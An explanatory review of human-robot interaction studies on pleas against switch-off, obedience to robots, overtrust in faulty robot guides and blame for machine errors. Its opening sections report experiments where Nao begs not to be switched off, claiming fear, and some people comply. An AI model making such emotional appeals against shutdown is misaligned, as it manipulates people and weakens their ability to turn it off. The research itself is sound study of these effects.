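Bartneck and colleagues take the longer hesitation as a sign that people saw the robot as more alive. It could also be ordinary courtesy, since people may be more willing to hear out a partner who has been helpful and polite. The clock started when the experimenter gave the instruction, so it included time participants spent listening to the robot beg. Each group had only 8 to 11 people, and the times varied so much that a few slow participants could have made a big difference. The researchers advise great care with the results.

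*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger experiment with 85 people, nearly all students. Participants planned a week's activities with Nao and then answered its questions on topics such as pizza and pasta. Nao joked and talked about its birthday with some people and stuck to the task with others. At the end, an experimenter announced over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao then begged about half of the participants not to, saying it was scared that it wouldn't get light again.

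When the robot objected to being switched off, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent. The objection was only a couple of sentences long, but it had more effect than the ten minutes of friendly, humanlike conversation beforehand, which made no significant difference to whether people left the robot on.

The plea also made people slower to switch the robot off. These are the average times among people who did so, measured from the end of the announcement or the plea:

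| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly robot | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |
| Task-focused robot | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |

People hesitated longest over the robot that had shown no personality until it begged for mercy. Horstmann and colleagues think the sudden emotion clashed with people's impression of a machine, so people needed time to make sense of it. If so, hesitation is a poor measure of sympathy, because people may pause out of surprise. People who were keen on technology hesitated especially long over a robot that objected, perhaps because they were curious about what it would do next.

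The 14 people who left the robot on gave clearer evidence of sympathy. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. In Gray and colleagues' terms, the first group was responding to apparent experience and the second to apparent agency. The plea expressed both a fear and a wish, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A robot that calmly said it would prefer to stay on would be a useful comparison.

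A robot's emotional appeals may work even on people who know it has no feelings. In an earlier study by Saunderson, also described by Popular Science, a robot was most persuasive when it said things like "I'll be happy if you do this." Participants were more likely to help even though they recognized that the robot had no such feelings. A humanlike body may add little to a robot's plea. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had humanoid and non-humanoid robots protest against a command. In the initial results, the robot's appearance didn't significantly affect what the people giving the commands did.

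### Who are people really obeying?

The main objection to these experiments is that the participants may have been obeying the human researchers, with the robot only relaying their orders. People who volunteer for a university study know that other people designed it, and they usually want to be good participants.

The Manitoba experiment is especially open to this objection. The robot told people that "we" needed more data and that the experiment required them to continue, so it was speaking for the researchers. The researchers had also said they were helping the engineering department test the robot, which gave participants another reason to stay. Vice reports that 76% of participants considered the robot a legitimate authority, although they found it hard to explain why. But several looked nervous or guilty when it said it was telling the lead researcher that the experiment was over. "No!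 Don't tell him that!" one of them said, then apologized to the robot and denied having wanted to stop the research. Cormier and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have attributed the authority to a person rather than the robot.

People will do a lot for researchers in robot experiments. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* reports interviews with participants who had agreed to strike a robot, and the influence of authority was one of their reasons. In a recent experiment based on Milgram's, with 40 people in each of four conditions, Doliński and Grzyb found that people were more obedient when the experimenter was physically present. This makes it more plausible that Saunderson's presence, rather than Pepper's modest role, made the helper robot more persuasive.

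Deference to the researchers can't fully explain why people obey a robot. In the Manitoba study, the actor and the robot worked for the same researchers and used the same prompts, but the actor got nearly twice as many people to continue to the end. If only the researchers' wishes mattered, it shouldn't have mattered who gave the prompts. The human experimenter in Milgram's study also got his authority from Yale and from science, and few people would have given shocks for him if he had stopped them in the street. A better explanation is that the institution supplies most of the authority, and the messenger can add to it or weaken it.

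Researchers can estimate the messenger's effect by keeping everything else the same. Bainbridge and colleagues did this by moving the robot from the room to a screen, and Horstmann and colleagues by adding a plea. In both experiments, the change to the robot affected what people did. The obedience studies lack a comparison with a messenger that nobody could mistake for a person, such as a printed card with the same four prompts. If 46% of people also kept renaming files when prompted by a card, Nao would have had no authority of its own. The server's 50% suggests that many people might obey the card.

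In Bartneck's experiment, the researcher told people to switch off a robot while it begged them not to, and every participant switched it off. Horstmann's participants were officially free to choose, and nearly a third of those who heard the robot's plea left it on. The two experiments used different robots and took place more than ten years apart, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a robot's pleas work mainly when no human has ordered otherwise.

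Even Horstmann's design doesn't completely remove the researcher's influence. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), participants rated the announcement at 2.92 on average, so many of them probably felt some pressure to switch the robot off. That would make it more impressive that 13 left it on. But some participants may have guessed that the researchers had scripted the plea and wanted to see whether it would work. Nobody mentioned this when explaining why they left the robot on, but they might not have admitted it.

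A cleaner test would vary the researcher's instructions and the robot's separately. The researcher would tell some participants to stop whenever they got bored, because the team already had enough data, and the robot would then insist that they continue. If they stayed, it would be hard to argue that they were obeying the researcher. Experiments outside the laboratory can also help. For example, a robot can ask passers-by who don't know they are in a study to let it through a security door. They may still assume, however, that the robot's owner has permission to send it in.

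For some practical purposes, it doesn't matter whether the authority is the robot's or the hospital's. A nurse who does what the robot Rosa asks is probably obeying the hospital, as the manager wants. But if a software error makes Rosa ask for the wrong thing, the nurse may give that request the same weight as one the manager had approved.

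## When do people follow a robot that is plainly wrong?

People often follow a robot even after seeing it make mistakes, but they are warier when its instruction is obviously bad. They seem most likely to follow a faulty robot when they are unsure of themselves and the robot looks designed for the job, even if it has no personal name or face.

### The emergency guide robot

The best-known evidence comes from a fire that Paul Robinette and colleagues staged at Georgia Tech, described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them the purpose of the study. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led them to a conference room, where they completed a survey and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, the robot first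 went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building rather than the doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs.

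*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost. Follow-up experiments gave other volunteers more reason to doubt it. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people still followed it in the fire. In another, it directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. That made people question it, but some still followed its directions. At most 16 volunteers took part in the follow-ups, so the results show that such behaviour can happen but can't establish how common it is.

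Following the robot to the back exit wasn't clearly a mistake. The hallway the volunteers had come through was smoky, and the robot sent them another way. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people in real emergencies sometimes ignore a nearby exit and leave by the entrance they know, a habit a good guide would correct. The evidence against the robot was its poor performance earlier, but a robot that is bad at finding meeting rooms might still guide people correctly to a fire exit. Only the dark room was plainly a bad place to go, and people began to have doubts there.

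The robot had a sign stating its role but no personal name or face, so people can overtrust a machine that isn't very humanlike. Several participants said that the sign, which lit up during the evacuation, made the robot seem more legitimate. Robinette wondered whether people would leave their babies with a robot if its sign said "child-care robot". The study didn't include a robot without a sign, so it didn't measure how much difference the sign made. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports that seemingly trivial additions such as signs can change the results of these experiments.

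### Mistakes that people don't notice

A robot's mistake may be obvious to the researchers who planned it but not to the person following the robot. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) built virtual mazes with a robot guide. They had to abandon several kinds of robot failure because people were too slow to spot them. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall, and people didn't realize it was stuck.

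For the main experiments, Robinette and colleagues chose two failures that people could recognize: a long detour, and stopping in a corner with no exit in sight. Online participants chose whether to use the robot, went through a maze, and then chose again before a second maze. In one experiment, they could earn a dollar for each maze, a bonus that started to shrink after 30 seconds. In the other, they had to imagine a real emergency and "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds.

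These are the shares of people who used the robot again, among those who had used it the first time:

| | Robot did well | Robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| Maze for a bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Maze as an emergency | 97% | 50% |

In both experiments, reported trust fell by about half after the robot failed. With only a bonus at stake, many people went on using a robot they said they didn't trust. Curiosity was the most common reason people gave in both experiments for staying with a bad guide. This is a problem for any study that treats following a robot as a sign of trust, because some people may just want to see where it goes.

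### Time pressure and fear

The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that people saw the robot as an authority figure and were more likely to trust it under the time pressure of an emergency. If so, people should be more forgiving of a faulty robot when they are in a hurry. In the virtual mazes, people were less forgiving in the emergency than when playing for a bonus. But the mazes aren't a good test of time pressure, because people decided whether to use the robot before the clock started. They also knew that the worst that could happen was losing a game.

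Fear may do more than haste to make people follow a faulty robot. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) suggest that people who feel in real danger may depend more on a robot, partly because it lets them share responsibility for what happens. This could explain why people followed the faulty robot through real smoke but not through a virtual maze. However, the robot's earlier mistakes also differed between the experiments. In the maze it had just failed at the task it was about to repeat, while in the building it had taken a roundabout route to a meeting room.

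In a later virtual experiment that Wagner describes, people had to decide during the emergency itself. A robot guided them to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, and after the emergency began it offered to help them get out. In some versions a robot led them all the way to the exit, and in others several robots stood along the route and pointed. Some people also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. These are the shares of people who followed the robots:

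| | Robot led the way | Robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | under 12% | 3% |

When a robot led the way, one earlier mistake deterred relatively few people from following it, and the crowd deterred more. Very few followed it when they had both reasons for doubt. People seem to have been weighing the evidence they had more than trusting the robot blindly. The robot in the staged fire also pointed the way and everybody followed it, so that result is far from typical. Wagner mentions another group's experiment in which about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot.

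Wagner's overall view is still that people rely on robots when they shouldn't, and he repeats it in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), a summary of a talk. He also acknowledges that this is hard to test, because researchers can't put people in real danger, and volunteers who see through a fake emergency may not behave as they would in a real one.

### Thinking that the robot knows better

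People also defer to robots when they have all the time they want. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people played drone operators. They saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, which they could change before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

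The robot's advice was random, and it told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. In the first experiment, 135 students changed their answers in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, 423 people recruited online changed their answers 67% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing.

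People deferred more when they were unsure and when they thought highly of the robot, as we would expect if they deferred because they thought it knew better. In the first experiment, people who changed their answers rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. People in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and in both experiments those who thought it more intelligent deferred to it more. They gave these ratings afterwards, though, so some may have been justifying what they had done.

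Changing their answers didn't make the students any more confident, so the robot may often have just tipped the balance between two guesses. Holbrook and colleagues think people might have realized that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. But that would have been hard to work out. Suppose that a participant is right 72% of the time and a good robot is right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

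0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.324

This comes to about 4 disagreements in 12 rounds, compared with 6 for the random robot. Few people would notice the difference, especially since nobody told them which answers were right. People who thought they were only guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree with them half the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people defer to a machine when they are unsure, but it doesn't show that they ignore clear signs that it is wrong.

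A good record can also make people think a robot is competent. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day, they could go on an exciting trip or take a dull drive to check on the cat. As the robot kept working, people checked less often, and their own experience influenced them more than a demonstration or other people's reports. In the fourth week, the robot failed for three days in a row, and the imaginary cat died if its owner had been on safari on those days. This may be why people stop checking a machine that usually works, but it can't explain why people followed a guide they had just watched get lost.

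### A robot at a locked door

Volunteers may follow a faulty robot because they assume the researchers wouldn't let them be harmed. If that were the only reason, people who didn't know they were in an experiment would be much more careful. Booth and colleagues tested this by leaving a small wheeled robot outside the locked entrances of two Harvard student residences. As people approached, it said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" Signs on the doors discouraged residents from letting others in behind them, and less than a week before the study, students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

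Sometimes the robot carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. These are the numbers of people and groups who let it in:

| | People on their own | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Robot with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

People will evidently take a risk for a robot even without the safety of a laboratory. A member of one group asked the plain robot whether it had a card to open the door. The robot only repeated its request, and the group let it in. But most people on their own refused the plain robot, and many said they didn't know what it was for. Those who helped may still have felt safe, because at a university it would be natural to assume that a stray robot was somebody's research project.

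In 15 of the 72 encounters, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these they helped it anyway. In some of the 15, the robot was asking to be let out. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have expected someone else, such as the security guard, to deal with the danger. One student did run to the guard, who knew about the study and let both the student and the robot in.

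The bomb result is less alarming than it sounds. People who mentioned a bomb were not significantly more likely to help than those who didn't (p = 0.078), and many of them may have thought of a bomb only during the interview afterwards. The researchers asked helpers what concerns they had, but asked those who refused why they refused, which may have prompted more of the helpers to mention a bomb.

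### Politeness and strange requests

People might also do what a robot asks because refusing feels rude. If so, they would probably comply even when they think the robot is faulty, as long as they lose little by complying. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, found something like this with a home companion robot that worked properly for some people and made mistakes for others. The robot then made unusual requests, such as throwing away private letters or pouring orange juice into a plant pot. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and trustworthy, but its faults seemed to make little difference to whether they did what it asked. More than half followed its faulty requests, according to *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017).

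A belief that the robot knew better doesn't explain this well, because its faults should have put people off. More likely, they were being polite or assumed that the researchers didn't mind what happened to the plant. They were, however, less likely to do things that they couldn't undo. Likewise, people in Holbrook's experiments were less willing to change their answer from civilians to enemies than from enemies to civilians. People seem to resist a robot more when a mistake would be serious and permanent.

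*Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which people took bricks of different values and a robot advised them by pointing. On the first move, people could see a brick of the highest possible value, so even a robot that knew more couldn't direct them to a better one. When the robot pointed to a brick they couldn't see, they took that one instead about 30% of the time. The researchers suggest that this was overtrust or kindness towards the robot. People may also have been testing it, since taking its advice once would help them decide whether to listen to it later.

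Politeness doesn't seem to be the main reason people opened the door at Harvard. If it were, the robot should have done about as well as a person. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents got into restricted areas of airports by following staff in 71 of 75 attempts. The plain robot did much worse with people who were alone. Airports in 1999 are a poor comparison for student housing, but the gap is large. Politeness also doesn't obviously explain why the cookies helped so much, unless it seems ruder to turn away a delivery.

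### Does it help to look human?

In Holbrook's second experiment, people changed their answers about as often when a humanlike machine disagreed with them as when less humanlike ones did, which is not what we would expect if people overtrust robots because they seem human. All three machines were virtual. The first had a humanlike body and face and responded to people's choices with speech and gestures. When it disagreed, people changed their answers 67.9% of the time. The second talked in the same way but had no face or humanlike body, and the rate was 68.9%. The third looked like the second and explained the task aloud, but then gave its advice only as text, and the rate was 65.1%.

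Responsive speech made a small difference, while a face and body had no detectable further effect. In the first experiment, it also made no difference whether the humanlike robot was in the room or on a screen. But people rated the three virtual machines as almost equally humanlike, from 2.30 to 2.61 on a five-point scale, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when one machine seems much more human than another. Holbrook and colleagues also think a face might matter more in a task such as judging people's intentions. A plain machine may look suitable for identifying images.

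The robot's apparent purpose made a much bigger difference at Harvard. The cookies and the company name raised its success rate with people who were alone from 19% to 76%. The robot also had a personal name, Gaia, but gave it only in answer to a question, so the name can't explain the difference. On the hospital ward, a sign reading "Pharmacy delivery" might get a robot through more locked doors than the name Rosa would.

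### Homes, hospitals and mines

Someone who relies on a care robot may have little to check it against. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered. Many of those who suspected a malfunction or tampering were still likely to follow its recommendation, regardless of how much the robot explained itself. The researchers attribute this to mental laziness, since going along with a machine takes less effort than arguing with it. But memory is unreliable too, so someone who doubts both their memory and the robot may reasonably follow the robot.

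People can also regain trust in a robot that is still making mistakes. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), younger adults trusted a bathing robot less when it began making errors, but their trust returned to its original level as they kept using it, even though the errors continued. They may have stopped noticing the errors or decided the errors were harmless, and if the errors were in fact harmless, it was sensible to trust the robot again.

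People who know about serious robot failures can be much less willing to trust a robot. *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* reports interviews about robots that search for trapped miners. During the 2006 Sago Mine disaster in the United States, one such robot's cable got tangled and it lost power within the first 40 feet. At Crandall Canyon a year later, dust and unstable ground stopped another. One interviewee refused to trust "anything electronic" and said that even a 1% failure rate was unacceptable. That may be too strict, since a robot that fails 1% of the time could still be safer than sending in a person. Interviews can't show what the miners would do if a robot pointed to the way out of a smoky tunnel, but the miners have had far more reason than Georgia Tech's volunteers to think about what happens when the robot is wrong.

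## Who is blamed when a humanlike machine fails?

People tend to blame a machine more when it seems to have a mind and made the mistake itself. They still put most of the blame on humans, and the person working alongside the machine may get more blame than they deserve. Much of the evidence comes from studies in which participants read about made-up errors that did not affect them.

A machine that seems to have a mind could get either less blame for a failure or more. Suppose a hospital robot named Rosa loses a dose of medicine. Nurses who see Rosa as a capable colleague might assume that something else went wrong, as they would with a colleague who rarely makes mistakes. But they might also think that a capable colleague should have known better, which few people would think about a trolley.

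Whether a humanlike machine is blamed more or less probably depends on who caused the harm and whether the machine could have avoided it. If a visitor knocked Rosa over, its apparent competence should reduce the blame, because people can assume it was doing its job properly. This fits the simulated car Iris, which people blamed less than its nameless twin after another driver caused the crash. If Rosa took the dose to the wrong bed, people would probably blame it more for seeming competent, because it would seem able to have avoided the mistake.

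Some experiments find that people blame a robot more for failing at its own task if it is humanlike or behaves autonomously. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes two. Hinds and colleagues found that people blamed a humanlike robot more than a machinelike one for a failed task. Kim and Hinds found that a robot got more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even if this behaviour had not directly contributed to the result.

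Blame may also depend on the kind of mind people see in the machine. Gray and colleagues found correlations suggesting that blame would depend more on perceived agency, the capacity to plan and act, than on the perceived capacity to feel. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues also list autonomy among the capacities that could lead people to hold a machine responsible, according to Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*.

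### The robot that withheld $20

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, and take part in a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. When the time was up, Robovie claimed that each student had found only five objects and wrongly denied them the prize.

Most of the students argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In 50-minute interviews afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame. They held it less accountable than a person but more accountable than an ordinary machine, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*.

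The accusations of lying suggest that students thought Robovie had intentions, because a lie requires an intention to deceive. People don't usually call a vending machine a liar when it keeps their money. With only 40 students, the true share of people who would blame Robovie could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly 80%. All the students dealt with the same robot and compared it with an imagined human and an imagined machine, so the experiment can't show whether a robot without a humanlike body would have been blamed less for the same miscount.

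Human operators in another room were controlling Robovie, as Time pointed out, so the students had really lost their prize to the researchers. Time also worried that if robots are to blame, "then, essentially, nobody is to blame". That worry is justified only if blaming a robot makes people blame the humans behind it less. A student could have thought Robovie was partly to blame and still blamed its programmers more.

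### Does the company get off more lightly?

Joo ran three studies for *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), and the results depended on how people expressed blame. In the first, 180 people read about moral violations based on real incidents, such as an AI that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among four parties, giving an average of 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

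People who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more and the company less. Its perceived capacity to feel mattered more than its perceived capacity to plan. When Joo considered both together, each extra point on a seven-point scale for emotions and personality was associated with about 4 percentage points more blame for the AI, compared with only 1 for awareness, planning and intention. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that blame depends mainly on agency. Joo suggests that people may think an agent has to understand others' feelings to grasp what its actions do to them. But few people thought the AI could feel much, with ratings averaging 1.57 out of 7, so the result depends on small differences near the bottom of the scale.

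In Joo's third study, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and was a fun-loving guy who played the guitar. These are the average shares of blame:

| | AI called Tony | AI with no description |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Its management team | 30.1% | 31.0% |
| The programmer | 25.4% | 22.5% |
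| The company | 23.2% | 29.5% |
| The government | 11.1% | 11.2% |

Tony got nearly twice as much blame as the AI with no description, and the company got about 6 points less. However, both p-values were just under 0.05 in one-tailed tests, so neither difference would have been significant in a two-tailed test. The shares of blame also had to add up to 100%, so anyone who blamed Tony more had to blame somebody else less.

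The second study avoided this problem by having 163 people rate each party's fault separately on a seven-point scale. One version of the AI was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. People blamed Tay more than an AI with no description (3.03 versus 2.36). They also blamed the company slightly more (6.04 versus 5.63), though this difference could be chance. Giving an AI a life story may therefore increase the blame it receives without reducing the blame on its makers. As Joo acknowledges, the company still got more blame than the AI in every study.

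A company might even hurt itself by giving its software a name. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how people respond to a brand after an error. People were generally more forgiving when an algorithm had made the mistake than when a human had. In one experiment, 157 people could donate part of their $1.50 payment to charity through an electronics retailer that had published an offensive advertisement about Covid-19. They gave an average of 21 cents if algorithms had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

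In another experiment, 372 people read that an investment company had lost its customers' money through an error by a "financial algorithm program", by "financial algorithm program Charles" or by a financial manager. They rated the company and said how much of a possible $5 bonus they would donate to a hunger charity through it:

| Who made the error | Attitude to the company (higher is better) | Donation |
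|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.25 | $2.05 |
| Algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | $1.60 |
| Human manager | 3.63 | $1.57 |

People responded to an error by Charles, a machine with a human name, almost exactly as they did to a human's error. The study is one of the cleanest tests of a personal name's effect, because Charles had no voice, face or life story and the researchers preregistered their plan. The effects are small, with a d of roughly 0.28 for attitude and 0.26 for donations. Srinivasan and Abi also tried only one name. Still, a company could lose a fair amount of goodwill if millions of customers each thought slightly less of it.

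The reason the name mattered is less clear. Srinivasan and Abi argue that people see more agency in a humanlike algorithm and so hold it more responsible. But participants rated the source of the error as hardly more human when it was called Charles (4.26 versus 4.15 out of 7). Perhaps the name made the program sound like a member of staff, whose employer is responsible for their mistakes. Or some people may have found it flippant to give a friendly name to something that had lost people's savings.

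Features other than a name can make people less forgiving. In a story about offensive posts on Twitter, people thought worse of the company (4.21 versus 4.76) when the faulty program was a machine learning algorithm, described by the researchers as learning from past data. People were also harsher when an algorithm had misjudged university applicants' personalities than when it had used the wrong test scores. Both results fit the idea that people blame a machine more when it seems to exercise judgment.

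Joo's third study seems to suggest that a humanlike machine protects the company, while the experiment with Charles suggests that it makes things worse for the company. The results may differ mostly because the studies asked different questions. Joo asked people to divide a fixed amount of blame, so any blame given to the AI left less for the company. Srinivasan and Abi asked what people thought of the company, and someone can be angry with both an employee and the firm that employs them. In Joo's separate ratings, the company got no less blame, which fits this explanation. However, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that when people blamed either a human or a machine more, they blamed the other less. They also found that people blamed whichever had broken a norm, and were no more lenient towards a machine than towards a human.

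### Angry customers and Jamie

Customers may also turn against a humanlike machine because it falls short of the expectations it raised. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues began by examining 461,689 customer chats with a telecommunications company's chatbot. The chatbot had a name, a cartoon picture of a young woman and a profile page listing likes and dislikes. Customers rated about 34,600 of the chats, giving an average of just over two stars out of five.

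Since every customer met the same chatbot, Crolic and colleagues counted how often people used its name, as a sign that they were treating it as a person. Among customers whose messages showed no anger, satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly with use of the name. Angry customers who used the name were less satisfied than those who didn't, but this doesn't prove that thinking of the chatbot as a person made them unhappier. Someone who has lost patience might use a name because they are annoyed, as parents sometimes do with children.

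The researchers asked people in several experiments to imagine having trouble with a camera they had ordered or wanted to buy. Each person then used a simulated chatbot, either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a picture and called itself "I". In one experiment with 197 usable responses, people who had read a story designed to make them angry gave Jamie 2.09 stars and the plain version 2.58. People who had read a calmer story rated Jamie slightly higher than the plain version, though the difference could be chance. In a similar experiment with a sad story, people rated Jamie clearly higher, at 2.53 stars to 1.90.

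A further experiment separated the picture from the name and wording. All 365 participants whose answers counted had read an angry story. When the chatbot left their problem unsettled, they rated the company like this, on a seven-point scale:

| Chatbot | Rating of the company |
|---|---|
| Automated Customer Service Center | 5.06 |
| Jamie, without a picture | 4.69 |
| Jamie, with a picture | 4.28 |

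The full version of Jamie clearly hurt the company. Without the picture, Jamie's rating did not differ significantly from that of either other version, so the name and the word "I" may or may not have done some harm. When the chatbot solved the problem, the version people had used made no difference.

Crolic and colleagues attribute these results to disappointed expectations. In another experiment, people expected more from Jamie than from the plain chatbot before the chat (5.50 versus 4.94 out of 7), but afterwards they rated the two chatbots' help about the same. Among angry people, those who had dealt with Jamie said they were less likely to buy the camera. In a later experiment, when the researchers told people not to get their hopes up, because the chatbot was "just a bot", people no longer expected more from Jamie than from the plain chatbot.

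Despite its title, *Blame the Bot* mostly measures satisfaction and what people thought of the company, and a customer can be dissatisfied without thinking that the chatbot did anything wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a humanlike cue can hurt a company than of whom people hold responsible. Still, they suggest that a humanlike design can backfire by raising expectations, even if nobody believes the machine has a mind. Participants knew that Jamie was an automated chatbot and still expected it to be more helpful.

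### The person nearest the machine

When an automated system fails, people often blame the operator, even one who had limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Unlike that part of a car, a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation, while the operator takes the blame.

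Elish's main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing into the system, but the reactor was losing water through a jammed valve. The control room had no direct indicator of the level in a key tank. Managers had also known about clogged pipes for weeks and kept the plant running. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline.

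On Flight 447, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The nose eventually rose so steeply that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

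These operators did make serious mistakes, but Elish argues that they were blamed out of proportion to their control, while designers, managers and regulators got less attention. That is hard to test with a few well-known accidents. Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story came out.

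Experiments support part of Elish's argument. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) reports that people blame a human more if the human could in theory have taken over from an AI, even if the human lacked the time or ability to do so. People also preferred machines with a manual mode even when the AI was more efficient and the manual mode cost extra. A driver might therefore pay more for a steering wheel that gives little control and makes others blame the driver more after a crash.

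None of the machines in Elish's main cases had a face or a personal name, so operators can take the blame even when a system doesn't seem human. But her account resembles the idea that people excuse a competent agent. Designers had presented the autopilot as smart enough to protect passengers from a pilot's mistakes, and when something went wrong, the pilots looked like the weak point. If people also saw a machine as a careful colleague, they might be even quicker to suspect the human beside it.

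### People who work with AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people hold a worker more responsible for a team's mistake when the worker's teammate is an AI. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about two-member teams that processed bank loans. An investigation found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more of it to the human worker.

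The worker got between 7 and 14 points more when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. The effect was about as large for a minor filing error as for falsified financial information. One study asked some people to imagine being the worker and others to judge a worker called Jo:

| | Teammate was an AI | Teammate was human |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Jo's responsibility | 64.1 | 55.1 |

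People judged themselves less harshly than they judged Jo, as we might expect. But they rated their own responsibility about 10 points higher when they imagined working with an AI, even though they could easily have blamed it.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as having little freedom to choose. In one study, ratings of each teammate's autonomy partly explained the shift in responsibility. In another, ratings of the teammate's mind did not explain it. However, the autonomy ratings might have tracked responsibility more closely just because the questions looked alike. The researchers measured autonomy and responsibility with similar sliders that compared the two teammates, but measured mind with a separate seven-point scale for one teammate.

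The slider may also have exaggerated how much people blame the worker, because it offered only the worker and the AI. Someone who blames the bank or the software's maker can't show that on the slider, and may move it towards the human because an employee seems closer to the real culprit than an AI does. In Joo's first study, where people could blame programmers, the company and the government, they gave the AI only 8% of the responsibility.

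The AI in these stories had no name, face or personality, so the studies don't show what happens when it seems human. If people blame the worker because the AI has little autonomy, they should shift some of that blame to an AI that seems to make its own decisions, much as managers in one experiment shifted accountability to an AI agent called ALEX-3. A humanlike AI might then protect the worker from blame better than a plain one.

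People may also accept less blame for their own mistakes than they expect to. Joo cites Dong and Bocian (2024), in which people took responsibility for good results they had achieved with an AI but shifted it to the AI when the results were bad. Nyilasy's participants had no job to lose and no customers to face, so they risked little by accepting the blame. A loan officer in a real investigation has much stronger reasons to blame the software.

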